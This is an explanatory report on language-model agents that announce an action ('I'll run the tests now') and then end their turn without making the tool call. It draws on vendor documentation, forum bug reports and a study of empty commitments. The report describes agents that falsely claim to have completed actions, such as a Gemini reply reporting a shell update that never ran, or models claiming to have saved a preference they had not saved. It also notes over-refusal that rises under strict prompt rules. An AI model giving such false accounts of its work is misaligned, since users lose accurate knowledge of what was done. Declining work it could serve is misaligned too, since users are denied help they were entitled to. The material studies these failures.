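# Announcing an action versus performing it in language model tool loops

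## How a tool loop runs, and how it can stop after an announcement

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to run a test suite or reconnect a network drive. That software treats certain parts of the model's output as commands and carries them out. People call the combination an agent. Most coding assistants and many customer-service bots now work this way.

Agents often make announcements, which are statements that they will take a specific action, such as "I'll run the tests now." The action usually follows within seconds, but sometimes the agent stops after the announcement and control returns to the user without the action being taken. This is an unperformed announcement, and it can happen because most systems determine whether an agent has finished without checking what it wrote.

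### From tokens to actions

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each represent an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens from these, and the software converts the new tokens back into text.

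Some of the new tokens may form a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model generates a call to a tool named `shell` with the input `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. Generating the call does not open the file. The harness, the software around the model, runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then generates again with the file's contents in its input.

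This cycle is the tool loop, and each model response inside it is a step. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
conversation = instructions + tool definitions + user message
repeat:
    response = model(conversation)
    add response to conversation
    if response contains no tool call:
        return response to the user      # the loop ends here
    results = run every tool call in response
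    add results to conversation
```

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models, describes a session in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. In the first step, Claude calls a tool that runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it makes an edit and runs the tests again, and they pass. The fourth step contains no tool call, only a sentence telling the user that the bug is fixed, which ends the loop. The full record of such a run, with its messages, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls it a "transcript" or "trace".

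A single response can contain both text and a tool call, so a model can announce an action and call the tool for it in the same step, but it can also announce the action without making the call. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the command-line version of the Copilot coding assistant, explains that every call to the model includes the full conversation history. An announcement is only text in that history, and the loop doesn't store the intention anywhere else or start a timer or background job to carry it out. The tests run only if the same response contains the tool call or something prompts the model to generate again.

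Suppose Claude had written "I'll fix the bug now" in the third step of the `auth.ts` session but generated no edit. The same branch of code that ended the successful session would have ended the loop there, with three tests still failing.

### What vendors mean by a turn

Vendors define "turn" differently. Here it means everything the agent does between receiving a user's message and handing control back, which can take many steps. Bolin uses the word this way, and so does *Running agents*, OpenAI's guide to its agent-building kit, which counts one run of the agent as one turn.

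In Anthropic's Agent SDK, however, a turn is one pass through the loop, so the `auth.ts` session has four turns where Bolin would count one. GitHub also uses this narrow sense, defining a turn as a single call to the model and its consequences. Some documents use both senses. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a run as one logical turn of a conversation, but its `max_turns` setting limits passes through the loop within that run.

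Copilot logs an `assistant.turn_end` event after every step, including steps in which the agent called a tool and continued. A search for that event therefore finds every step of a run, and only the last one can be where the agent announced an action and stopped.

### The exit rule

The fifth line of the pseudocode gives the usual exit rule, which ends the turn when a response has no tool call. The documentation for the major kits describes it in nearly the same terms. The Python edition of OpenAI's guide counts an output as final if it is text of the desired type and "there are no tool calls." GitHub calls its loop "purely mechanical" and has the model determine when to stop. *Agent Loop*, the documentation for the Strands Agents framework, goes a little further by describing the end of a turn as the point where the model "has no further actions to take." It classes this as normal, successful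 termination.

The harness detects only that the response contains no tool call. This usually means that the model had nothing further to do, but not when the model has announced an action without performing it.

The rule is still useful because an agent must be able to answer or ask a question, and it does both by writing text without calling a tool. A harness that continued the loop after every such message would never let the user reply. However, Langroid's *Handling a non-tool LLM message*, from the documentation of an open-source agent framework, explains that when a response has no tool call, it is unclear whether the model forgot the call or garbled it, meant the text as a conversational answer, or meant it as the final result of the task. By default, Langroid's handler for such messages does nothing, and the developer has to choose how to interpret them.

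Each response from a model provider's interface comes with a stop reason, a field that records why generation ended. OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference for one of its interfaces, calls the field `finish_reason`. Its value is `tool_calls` if the model called a tool, `length` if the output reached the token limit, `content_filter` if a filter removed content, and `stop` if the model reached "a natural stop point" or a stop sequence supplied by the developer. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* lists similar values: `tool_use` if the model called a tool, `max_tokens` if the response reached the token limit, `refusal` if the model declined to respond on safety grounds, and `end_turn` if the response finished naturally.

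These values describe how text generation ended. They don't indicate whether the task is done. A response that ends by announcing an action it doesn't contain gets `stop` or `end_turn`, as a correct answer would. Anthropic presents the field as part of every successful response, separate from errors. A newer Anthropic page, *Stop reasons and fallback*, pairs each value with advice for the developer, and the advice for `end_turn` is "Use the response."

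Some harnesses check the stop reason to decide whether to continue, while others look for the call itself. Anthropic's sample loops exit when the stop reason is anything other than `tool_use`. In *Function call with finish_reason of stop*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor advises against relying on this field because a response can contain a call and still have the reason `stop`. A harness that relied on the field would then discard a real call. To the user, this looks much like the model announcing an action without performing it, but it is a different fault. If the model has produced no call, both tests end the turn.

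### "One moment please!"

In 2025 a developer described a clear instance on the same forum, in *GPT-4.1 sometimes says “One moment…” / “Hang tight…” but never calls a tool*. The application gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about ten tools, which the model usually called without trouble. Sometimes, however, it wrote that it was about to act, but the response contained no call.

The post's example concerns a user's M drive, a folder on the company network. The harness sent the model the conversation and the tool definitions. The model wrote, "I'll now look for a way to automatically restore your M drive." It added that it would make the repair itself if it could, and would otherwise guide the user through a quick fix. It finished with "One moment please!" The response had the stop reason `stop` and contained no tool call.

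The table sets this response beside the same step with a call in it. The tool `check_drive` is an invention for the comparison.

| | As the developer received it | With the call included |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the user | Will look for a way to restore the drive; "One moment please!" | The same |
| Tool call | None | `check_drive`, with the input `M:` |
| Stop reason | `stop` | `tool_calls` |
| What the harness does next | Shows the text and waits for the user | Runs the check, appends the result, queries the model again |
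| What can follow without the user | Nothing | A repair, or instructions based on the result |

The same text is a preamble in the right-hand column (a short message before a tool call that tells the user what comes next) and an unperformed announcement in the left-hand column. Many applications stream text to the screen while the model is still generating, so a user who sees "One moment please!" appear can't tell whether a tool call will follow.

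A reader who sees "One moment please!" expects more to follow, because asking someone to wait makes sense only if something will happen in the meantime. A person at a help desk who typed those words would presumably be opening another window. But the harness ends the loop after any message without a tool call, whatever its wording, so "One moment please!" has the same result as "Your drive is back". While the user waits, the model is not working on the drive or on anything else for that conversation.

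The developer saw the behaviour in both of OpenAI's main programming interfaces and reproduced it in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, so a bug in the developer's harness is an unlikely explanation. A broken set-up is also unlikely, because tools worked whenever the model called them. The post doesn't establish whether the model never generated a call or OpenAI's software failed to recognise a malformed one, a kind of bug the developer asked about. The post gives no rate, but the behaviour was intermittent and seemed more frequent with certain inputs. Two other developers replied that they had the same problem, one of them "in very few cases." In another thread, *Gpt-4.1 is not invoking tools*, a developer described GPT-4.1 telling the user that a tool was starting and then not invoking it.

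### What the stop costs

A user who is present can restart the loop by typing almost anything. The new message starts a new turn, the harness resends the history with the announcement in it, and the model gets another chance to generate the call. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, its 2026 guide to one of its strongest models, reports that on complex, unsupervised work the model sometimes describes its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for a step the user has already requested. Users then have to reply "continue" or "go ahead." Anthropic considers this tolerable in pair programming, where a person is following along, but a waste of the model's capacity for long tasks.

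The problem is less tolerable when the second attempt also fails. In *LLM failling to call edit file tool*, on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complained of having to ask three or more times. The agent would make a plan and write that it was going ahead with the edits, but the response would end there. Each repeated request used up part of the user's prompt allowance and, in the editor's slow mode, meant another wait for output that the previous prompt should have produced. This is one customer's account.

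In an unattended run, nobody is there to type "continue," so the work stops, and it may stop without an error. Under Anthropic's Agent SDK, a run that ends on a text-only response returns that text as its final result. If the text is "Next, I'll update the tests," the program that launched the run receives that sentence and no error. The job can then appear finished until somebody reads the output or notices that the tests are unchanged. By contrast, a run that reaches its step limit ends with a result marked `error_max_turns`, and a program that launched it as a single query receives an error.

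GitHub Copilot distinguishes between the loop ending and the task being complete. It emits `session.idle` whenever the loop ends, which GitHub describes as a mechanical signal that the agent has stopped processing. To indicate that it considers the task fulfilled, the model has to send `session.task_complete` explicitly, and it often doesn't. In ordinary chat, the loop can still end without this signal, but in Copilot's autonomous mode the harness prompts the model to continue.

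So a harness can follow its rule correctly, and the provider's interface can report a normal ending, even though the model told the user it would act and the loop stopped before it did. The rest of this report defines this failure, distinguishing it from turns that wrongly end on a false report or a needless question. It also covers how common the failure is, why a model announces a call without going on to make it, and what in the harness or in training prevents the failure.

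## What separates an announcement, a promise and a report from an act

While fixing a login bug, an agent might write "I'll run the tests now," "I'll let you know when the build finishes" and "I've updated the changelog." Each can be wrong because a tool call is missing. But the announcement is about the current turn, the promise is about a time when the agent may no longer be running, and the report is about the past. They need different remedies, so it makes little sense to count them together.

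An announcement is unperformed if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent states, speaking for itself, that it will take a specific action.
2. The action is due in the current turn.
3. The agent has a tool that can perform the action.
4. The turn ends without a matching tool call, either in the same response as the announcement or after it.
5. The agent has not told the user about a change of plan.

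The neighbouring faults have names of their own:

| What the agent writes | When the action is due | What is missing | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll run the tests now." | This turn | A call that runs the tests | Unperformed announcement |
| "I'll remind you tomorrow," with no scheduler | After the turn | Any tool that could do it | Empty commitment |
| "I'll remind you tomorrow," with a scheduler | After the turn | A call to the scheduler | Unanchored commitment |
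| "Done! Reminder set." | Already past | A call that set the reminder | False action claim |
| Nothing about the next step | This turn | The rest of the requested work | Early stopping |

Most unperformed announcements are also cases of early stopping, because the agent hands back control before finishing the requested work. But an agent can also stop early, for example with a cheerful summary, without ever having said it would do the step it left out.

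### Why the missing action is the fault

The definition assumes that when an agent writes "I'll run the tests now" and doesn't run them, the mistake is in the action, not the sentence. An example from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) explains why. A man buys what is on his shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. Anscombe asks what has gone wrong, for each man's list, if it doesn't match what the shopper bought. The philosopher John Searle retells the story in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* to sort kinds of speech. In his version, the man has bought pork chops instead of bacon. If the detective has written "bacon", he can change it to "pork chops". The shopper can't fix his mistake by editing his list, because he would still have no bacon.

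Searle says that reports differ from promises and requests in their direction of fit. A report has to match the world, whereas a promise or request describes something the world must be made to match. Frost (2012) notes that philosophers usually explain Anscombe's distinction between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance in terms of direction of fit.

An agent that writes "All tests pass" after a failing run has made the detective's mistake, which it can fix by correcting the sentence. If it writes "I'll run the tests now" and stops, it has made the shopper's mistake, and deleting the announcement wouldn't fix that because the tests still wouldn't have run.

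Searle calls speech acts that commit the speaker, more or less strongly, to a future course of action, such as promises, vows and pledges, "commissives". Announcing is not a separate category in this scheme, because people can announce orders and reports as well as promises, so calling a sentence an announcement leaves open how strongly it commits anyone. "I'll run the tests now" is weaker than a typical promise. *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, a summary of another of his papers, lists the rule that a promise must not be about something both sides find obvious the speaker will do anyway, and running the tests is an obvious part of fixing a bug. The sentence is closer to a progress note than to a vow, but it still gives the user a reason to expect the tests to run before the agent stops.

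Some sentences that begin with "I'll" are forecasts and don't commit the agent to anything. If an agent says "I'll run out of context before I finish" and then finishes, nobody would fault it. Anscombe's test for telling a forecast from an expression of intention is to ask "Why?" According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), a first-person statement about the future expresses an intention if a particular sense of that question applies to it. The question has to ask for a reason for acting. If the agent says "I'll run the tests", it can answer "Because I just changed the login code", which is a reason to run them. If it says it will run out of context, "Because the files are long" is evidence that it will.

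### Whether the model has to mean it

All this philosophy is about people, and it may not apply to language models. Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, argues that taking a mark as a message involves regarding it as the product of a being with certain intentions. If scholars were certain that water erosion had made the Mayan hieroglyphs, they would have nothing to decipher. Someone who accepts this and doubts that models have intentions should also doubt that a model can promise anything.

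The definition of an unperformed announcement doesn't depend on settling that, because expressing an intention is different from having one, even among people. A man who promises to come to dinner without intending to come still expresses the intention. Searle and Vanderveken (1985), in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, accept that an insincere promise can succeed as a promise, although a defective one. But they also hold that the kind of act a speaker performs depends on the speaker's intentions, so their theory doesn't show that a model's output is a promise. The definition requires only that ordinary readers of English take "I'll run the tests now" to express an intention to run them.

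The third condition, that a suitable tool exists, also has a counterpart in their theory. A person who promises to do something presupposes being able to do it. Searle and Vanderveken treat this ability as a fact about the situation rather than a state of the speaker's mind. A labeller can check whether an agent has it by looking at the agent's list of tools.

Anscombe separates two ways a statement such as "I'll run the tests" can be false. The speaker may be lying or may not carry out the intention. Whether a model lied would depend on its internal state when it generated the sentence, but whether it carried out the action depends on which tool calls followed. The definition uses only the calls, so announcing an action without performing it is not, by itself, evidence of deception.

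### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks whether the tests pass. The agent writes "Let me check," lists the files in a folder, reports that the project has a folder of tests, and stops. It made a tool call, but the wrong one for the check it announced, because listing files doesn't show whether the tests pass.

Anscombe also observed that one action can have many true descriptions. A man moving his arm up and down may also be pumping water and replenishing a house's water supply. Similarly, a single shell command can both run the tests and check a fix. A call matches an announcement if the announcement's description is true of the call. Listing a folder isn't checking whether the tests pass, so this announcement is unperformed. Reading the log of a recent test run would have matched "Let me check," but not "I'll run the tests." A matching call that returns an error still counts, because the agent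 acted and the tool failed.

Under this standard, vague announcements are easier to fulfil than precise ones, so an agent could raise its follow-through rate by writing "I'll look into it" more often. It also helps to record wrong calls separately from missing calls, since choosing the wrong tool is a different problem from stopping.

A plan the user asked for is not an unperformed announcement, even if it is worded like one. Suppose the user asks how the agent would migrate a database, and the agent replies, "First I'll back up the tables, then I'll copy them across." The user asked for a description of the steps, so no action is due until the user approves it. If the user had written "Plan the migration and then do it," the same reply with no tool calls after it would be an unperformed announcement.

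Searle classes questions as attempts to get the hearer to say something. "Shall I apply this?" also contains an offer, which Searle and Vanderveken analyse as a promise that binds only if the hearer accepts. On either reading, the agent has no obligation to apply the change until the user answers. If the user has already told the agent to apply it, the question is a case of early stopping and may be a nuisance.

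"I'll apply this unless you object" is worse if the agent then ends its turn, because the commitment is empty. The agent would need another turn to act, but a user who has no objection says nothing. An ordinary tool loop can't detect that silence, so it doesn't start a new turn.

**A plan dropped after new evidence.** An agent writes "I'll upgrade the library," reads the release notes, and finds that the new version breaks the application. It should drop the plan. If it tells the user, the fifth condition isn't met and there is no failure. If it quietly stops, or notes the change only in reasoning the user can't see, the user may go on believing the upgrade happened. The announcement is then unperformed, even though the agent was right not to upgrade.

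The labeller doesn't have to decide whether the reason was a good one. "The tests are slow, so I skipped them" counts as a stated change of plan even though the excuse is poor. Bad reasons are still a problem, however. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had promised a member of a team to do something later, such as book a room. In some episodes, a colleague then claimed that the action was impossible. By the paper's standard, the agent should check such a claim before dropping the promise. When the operator had set no policy about cancellations, GPT-6.1 Sol called the checking tool in 65% of runs, Qwen3.8-27B in 56%, and the other four models in at most 35%. These were promises for later rather than announcements, but the results suggest that "it turned out to be impossible" is sometimes a claim nobody verified.

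If an agent writes "Next, I'll update the tests," spends nine steps reading files and then edits the tests, it has followed through, because it has until the end of the turn to act. A labeller therefore needs to see the whole turn. The action must also come after the announcement. If the agent runs the tests, edits a file, writes "I'll run the tests again" and stops, the earlier run doesn't fulfil the announcement.

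### Promises for after the turn

An agent can also promise to do something after its turn has ended. It may answer "I'll remind you at 9" and have no means of running at 9. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures on a large scale how often agents have no way to keep such promises. It uses requests whose results have to outlast the reply, such as a reminder for tomorrow or a message when a build finishes.

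The paper represents a commitment as a tuple, c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. For "I'll remind you at 9", x is the agent, y is the user, α is the reminder, φ is the arrival of 9 o'clock, δ is perhaps a few minutes, and ρ could be the user cancelling the request.

The commitment is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry out α when φ holds and within δ. It can fail in three ways:

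- **Capability failure:** nothing the agent has can perform the action. An agent without an email tool writes, "I'll email you the summary."
- **Temporal failure:** the action falls at a time when the agent won't be running, and it can't schedule anything.
- **Agentive failure:** a third party has to act, and the agent has no way to pass the task on. "A colleague will call you back" is an example if there is no ticketing system.

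If a suitable tool does exist, the promise is feasible, but the agent still has to use it. The paper calls a promise anchored if the agent calls a suitable tool in the same turn and unanchored if it doesn't. The check tests only whether the agent called such a tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

Each response gets one of eight labels, according to the first rule that fits. Three are failures: a false action claim, an empty commitment and an unanchored commitment. Three are good outcomes, in which the agent anchors its promise, completes the request within the turn, or explains that it can't do what the user wants (a deferral). The seventh, over-refusal, is for declining a request that the agent could have served, and the last covers everything else, including replies that only ask a question.

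#### The experiment

The dataset contains 293 requests: 93 for reminders or follow-ups, and 50 each for monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and remembering something for another conversation. Of these, 153 were written from templates, and the rest came from collections of voice commands and customer-support messages. No requests from two large collections of chatbot logs passed review, because people there ask for text and hardly ever for later action.

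Each model ran in five set-ups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the basic tools plus one of a scheduler, a memory store or a ticketing system. The system prompt either left out how the agent runs or explained it in a few plain sentences ("You run only when the user sends a message"). It also told the model that it was either a general assistant or a support agent for a utility company. The loop ended at the first message without a tool call, or after five rounds of tool use.

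Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered every request in all 20 combinations, which gave 23,440 responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced another 5,860 in a separate run.

As general assistants with no tools and no statement about how they ran, the open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of responses and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. In the same setup, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of responses and deferred in 81.6%. It made no false action claim in any condition. The comparison is loose because GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled every response, including its own, and ran with different sampling settings.

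The 45.9% figure also depends heavily on the mix of requests. Without tools, and with both roles combined, the open-weight models failed on 82.0% of memory requests but only 18.8% of monitoring requests. The problem used to be rare in ordinary use. The estimated rate, corrected for false alarms, was about 0.39 empty commitments per 1,000 replies in logs of 2023–24 chatbots that had no tools.

Adding a tool helped when it suited the request. The failure rate was 32.8% with basic tools, 28.8% with memory, 23.7% with tickets and 14.8% with a scheduler. False action claims were most common with memory, appearing in 10.4% of responses. In that set-up, Llama saved the user's preference with a tool call in 62.8% of responses and made few false claims. The other three models saved it in under 20% of responses and falsely claimed to have saved it in 10.9% to 15.7%.

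#### Promising without calling the tool

In this study, unanchored commitments come closest to unperformed announcements. The tool exists and the model says it will act, but it makes no call. With a scheduler available, the open-weight models left out the call for 16.4% of the feasible commitments that needed one. More than half of these omissions were in replies that mainly asked for information the call required, such as "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind you?" Without those replies, the rate is 7.6%.

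The table below shows Tang and colleagues' percentages for each model in the general-assistant role. The last three columns are for the set-up with a scheduler.

| Model | Failures, no tools | Unanchored | Unanchored, counting clarifying replies | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 38 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60 | 9 | 22 | 3 |
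| Four models pooled | 46 | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 1 | – | 0 |

The unanchored rates are percentages of commitments rather than responses. Many successful replies contain no commitment ("Done, reminder set"), so the rates are based on small numbers of commitments. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 4%.

Excluding clarifying replies lowers Gemma's rate from 9% to zero and Ministral's by more than half, but leaves Llama's unchanged. Anyone counting unperformed announcements faces the same difficulty. "I'll set that up for you. What time?" is a reasonable way to end a turn, but a crude search for turns that contain "I'll" but no tool call would count it as a failure.

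#### Three fixes

The paper tested three fixes on the open-weight models. The first added facts about the runtime to the system prompt. The second added a "capability card" with direct instructions, including to call the right tool immediately and never to promise a later action without having scheduled it. The third ran the paper's automatic checker on each finished reply and had the same model rewrite any that the checker flagged. The table shows the change in percentage points for each fix.

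| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler | Unanchored, scheduler | Over-refusals, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +6.4 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +0.7 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | −5.6 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts helps when the agent can't act on a request, because the model more often says that it can't. When the agent has a scheduler, stating the facts has no measurable benefit, and the increase in unanchored promises could be due to chance. With a scheduler, the card also more than doubles the over-refusal rate from a baseline of 6.9%. Some models responded to a strict rule about promises by declining to set reminders that they could have set.

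Rewriting scores best of the three fixes, though it raises over-refusal by 0.8 points with a scheduler and 5.0 with memory. But it changes only the text, not the tool calls. In Anscombe's terms, it edits the shopping list. That's legitimate here because the user hasn't seen the first version and nobody has relied on it. An honest "I haven't set a reminder" is also better than a false promise, but the user still doesn't get the reminder. None of the three fixes reliably got a model to call the scheduler whenever it made a promise, and that call is what an unperformed announcement lacks.

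#### How far to trust the labels

To test the checker, two people labelled 300 of the responses, including 100 that both of them labelled. They agreed closely with each other about the outcome (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The checker agreed with them less well, at 0.70. It caught 92% of the responses that the annotators called failures, but only 69% of the responses it flagged were failures in their judgment. It typically erred by labelling a deferral or a clarifying question as an empty commitment. If every such disagreement were a false alarm, the headline rate would fall from 45.9% to 31.5%.

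The study's rates of 45.9% and 4.4% measure a related failure, not how often agents announce an action and fail to take it. The checker's instructions exclude any narration of steps "done in, or meant for, this turn," such as "Next, I'll read the config." If an agent wrote that sentence and stopped, the checker would find no commitment. It would probably find none in the "One moment please!" message about the M drive either, since that message also described something the agent was about to do immediately.

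### Reports of things that didn't happen

A false action claim can begin much like an unperformed announcement. In *Critical "Execution Hallucination" in Gemini API Shell-Tool Integration*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user TrentTompkins describes an application in which Gemini 1.5 could open the Windows calculator through a shell tool. With more complicated commands, the model described the call in its visible reasoning but did not make it, and its reply to the user reported success. This is one person's account of an old model that Google no longer supports.

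The reply claimed that the update was complete, so it belongs with false reports of finished work, which researchers have measured separately. If it had ended with "I'll update the database now," it would have been an unperformed announcement. An announcement followed by silence at least gives the user a hint that something is unfinished, whereas a false report gives the user a reason to stop looking.

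TrentTompkins also quotes the model explaining its failure as a gap between forming an intention and triggering the tool. The model wrote this after the user had shown it logs with the commands missing. The explanation is a plausible continuation of that conversation and is little evidence about the mechanism.

### Failures outside the model

A turn can look exactly like an announcement without an act even when the model did nothing wrong. The software that carries the model's output may be at fault, or a limit may have cut the output off.

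**The call arrives as plain text.** Each model family learns its own notation for tool calls during training, and the server that hosts the model has to convert that notation into the structured field that the harness reads. *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is* (Wilson, 2026), a guide from the voice-agent company LiveKit, explains that a server with no parser for the notation passes the call through as an ordinary message. The harness then finds no call, and a voice agent may read the markup aloud to a customer. Changing the prompt won't help, because the model has already produced a well-formed call.

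Wilson suggests a test that takes about a minute. The developer bypasses the agent, sends the server a weather question and a weather tool, and checks where the tool call appears in the response. If it's in the message text, the server is at fault. LiveKit sells a hosting service that parses tool calls, so it has an interest in blaming other people's servers, but anybody can run the test.

**The parser loses the call.** Models that reason before answering need two parsers, one to separate the reasoning from the reply and another to extract the call. Wilson warns that if either is missing, tool calling can fail silently. A lost call is harder to spot than markup in a message. If the call is inside the reasoning and the server strips that out, the developer may see only "Let me look that up" and a normal stop reason. The raw output would show the call, but customers of a hosted model often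 can't see that output. A harness that relies on the stop reason can also lose a call.

**The model never received the tools.** CoreRasurae (2026), in *LLMAgent does not implement tool calling*, reported a bug in an agent library. Users could list tools in a configuration file, but the library only stored the list and left the tool definitions out of its request to the model. The system prompt still told the model to use tools, so it wrote text that resembled tool calls and invented the results, including a path in a folder that didn't exist. An announcement from this agent fails the third condition because the model had no tool to call.

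**The output hit a token limit.** An agent usually writes its announcement before the call. If the response reaches its maximum length in between, the log contains the announcement but no call. A stop reason of `length` or `max_tokens` indicates this. A step limit can similarly stop the agent before it performs an action it announced earlier.

### Labelling a logged turn

The checks below start with the easiest and end with the ones that need judgment. The log should include the request sent to the model, with its tool definitions, as well as the conversation.

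1. **Collect the whole turn,** from the user's message to the point where the agent handed back control. If a token limit, a step limit, an error or an interruption ended it, label it as cut off and go no further.
2. **Look for a technical fault.** Check that the request contained tool definitions, that no message contains a call written as text, and that the harness didn't discard a call. Where possible, check the raw output too.
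3. **List the announcements.** Include each specific action that the agent said it would take, and count repeated announcements of the same action once. Leave out forecasts, plans that the user asked to see, offers, questions, statements of ability ("I can set reminders") and anything the agent drafted for the user to send.
4. **Decide when each action was due.** If it was due after the turn, check whether a tool could have secured it. If none could, it's an empty commitment. If one could and the agent didn't call it, it's an unanchored commitment.
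5. **Check that the action was possible.** If no available tool could perform an action due in this turn, record the announcement as impossible and keep it out of the count.
6. **Look for a matching call,** in the same response as the announcement or in any later step. If there is one, the agent followed through, even if the tool returned an error.
7. **Read the rest of the turn.** If the agent told the user that it had changed its plan, or asked for something it needed before it could act, record that instead.
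8. **Label whatever remains as an unperformed announcement,** and note whether the agent made a wrong call or none at all.

False action claims need a separate pass through the turn, because a single reply can contain a false report and an unperformed announcement.

The M drive message passes most of these checks. The response wasn't cut off, the action was due "now", and no call or change of plan followed. Step 5 depends on whether one of the application's tools could have investigated the drive, and the developer evidently expected that one could. Step 2 is less certain, because the developer couldn't rule out that OpenAI's software had dropped a malformed call. The message's label is therefore "unperformed announcement, raw output not checked."

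## How often agents announce an action and do not take it

To calculate a rate, somebody would have to label a large sample of turns and divide the number of unperformed announcements by the number of turns, steps or announcements. The companies that develop the models have the logs to do this. In their prompting guides, they confirm the behaviour in models from April 2025 to at least September 2026, but they describe its frequency with words such as "occasionally" and "sometimes."

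### What the developers report

The earliest of these guides covers GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. *Using GPT-4.1* includes the system prompt that produced OpenAI's best score for the model on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in open-source software. In that prompt, OpenAI tells the model that when it says it will make a tool call, it must "ACTUALLY make the tool call, instead of ending your turn." OpenAI doesn't explain why it added the instruction, but it would have had little reason to do so if the model always made the calls it announced.

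The guide also reports that three general reminders raised OpenAI's internal score on the same test by "close to 20%," but that gain doesn't indicate how often GPT-4.1 announced a call and left it out. The reminders told the model to keep going until it had solved the problem, to use its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each call. None of them is the instruction about announced calls, and even the reminder to keep going would prevent many kinds of early stop, including stops with no announcement.

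OpenAI's sample output for this prompt shows the same kind of message, but includes the tool call. The bug report is little more than the misspelled word "Typerror." The model replies that this is too vague, lists the missing information, and ends by proposing to start with the contents of the `/testbed` folder. Most of the text reads like a request for more information, but the response also contains a call that lists the folder, so the loop continues.

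*Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide to a 2026 model that can work for hours or days on one task, describes the failure most directly. Deep into a long session, the model can "occasionally end a turn with a text-only statement of intent," such as "I'll now run X," without making the tool call. The guide puts this under the heading "Rare cases of early stopping," together with pauses to ask for permission the model doesn't need. A count of everything under that heading would therefore include needless questions as well as announced actions the model didn't take.

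For the next model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic links the behaviour to complex, unsupervised work instead of long sessions, and replaces "rare" with "sometimes." This change in wording is not enough to show that the behaviour became more common, because the two guides describe different conditions and neither includes a count.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists a similar symptom, in which an unattended agent reports progress and then stops partway through a long task. According to Osmani (2026), in *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, the model sometimes ends its turn on long tasks with an offer to continue, a list of choices that don't block the work, or a summary that names the next step. Only the summary is likely to be an unperformed announcement, depending on its wording. "Next, I'll migrate the refund endpoint" is one. "The refund endpoint still needs migrating"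 doesn't commit the agent to doing the work, so an agent that stops there has only stopped early.

The guides to newer models describe early stopping without singling out announcements. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model sometimes ends its turn by listing remaining work, offering to continue, or stopping at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, which is closer to asking a question than to announcing an action. OpenAI also suggests prompts, based on behaviour it has seen in the GPT-6.2 models, that tell the model not to finish on a plan or a suggested next step.

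The GPT-6.2 guide has no equivalent of the instruction to make an announced call. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's newer models rarely need it, because a prompting guide covers selected problems. In Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, an index summarising each model's guide omits a problem that some of the guides cover. The index mentions early stopping for Claude Haiku 5.5 and finishing long tasks for Fable 5.1 and 5.2. It mentions neither for Fable 5 or Opus 5.5, although both of those guides cover turns that end too soon.

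The positive reports are stronger evidence, because a vendor has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. Anthropic's Fable 5 guide introduces the patterns as those that most often need tuning, so the behaviour was presumably common or disruptive enough for customers to need advice about it. The rate could still be anywhere from one turn in ten to one in many thousands.

Figures for related failures can't narrow that range. Tang and colleagues measured promises to act later, not announcements. Anthropic tested Fable 5 for false reports of progress, which are claims about past work, and found that telling the model to check each claim against a tool result nearly eliminated them. Some of the test tasks were designed to provoke false reports, so even a published rate from them wouldn't describe ordinary use.

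### A failure in a fresh chat

One user's bug report on Cursor's forum, *Agent ends turn after updateTodos only*, suggests that an agent can announce an action and not take it even without a long session. The user was running GPT-5.5 through a personal API key. The agent wrote that it would save changes to `shg_visualizer.py`, but it updated its to-do list and ended the turn without calling any tool that could have edited the file. The interface showed 1 minute 13 seconds of work and a to-do count of two out of three.

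The to-do update was a tool call, but not the one announced. The user reproduced the problem in a new chat, with a prompt that explicitly required the edits in that turn. If the model was at fault, neither a long history nor an unclear request can fully explain the problem. The user also reported that the backend had recorded a normal end of turn, but a tool call could still have been lost.

### What to divide by

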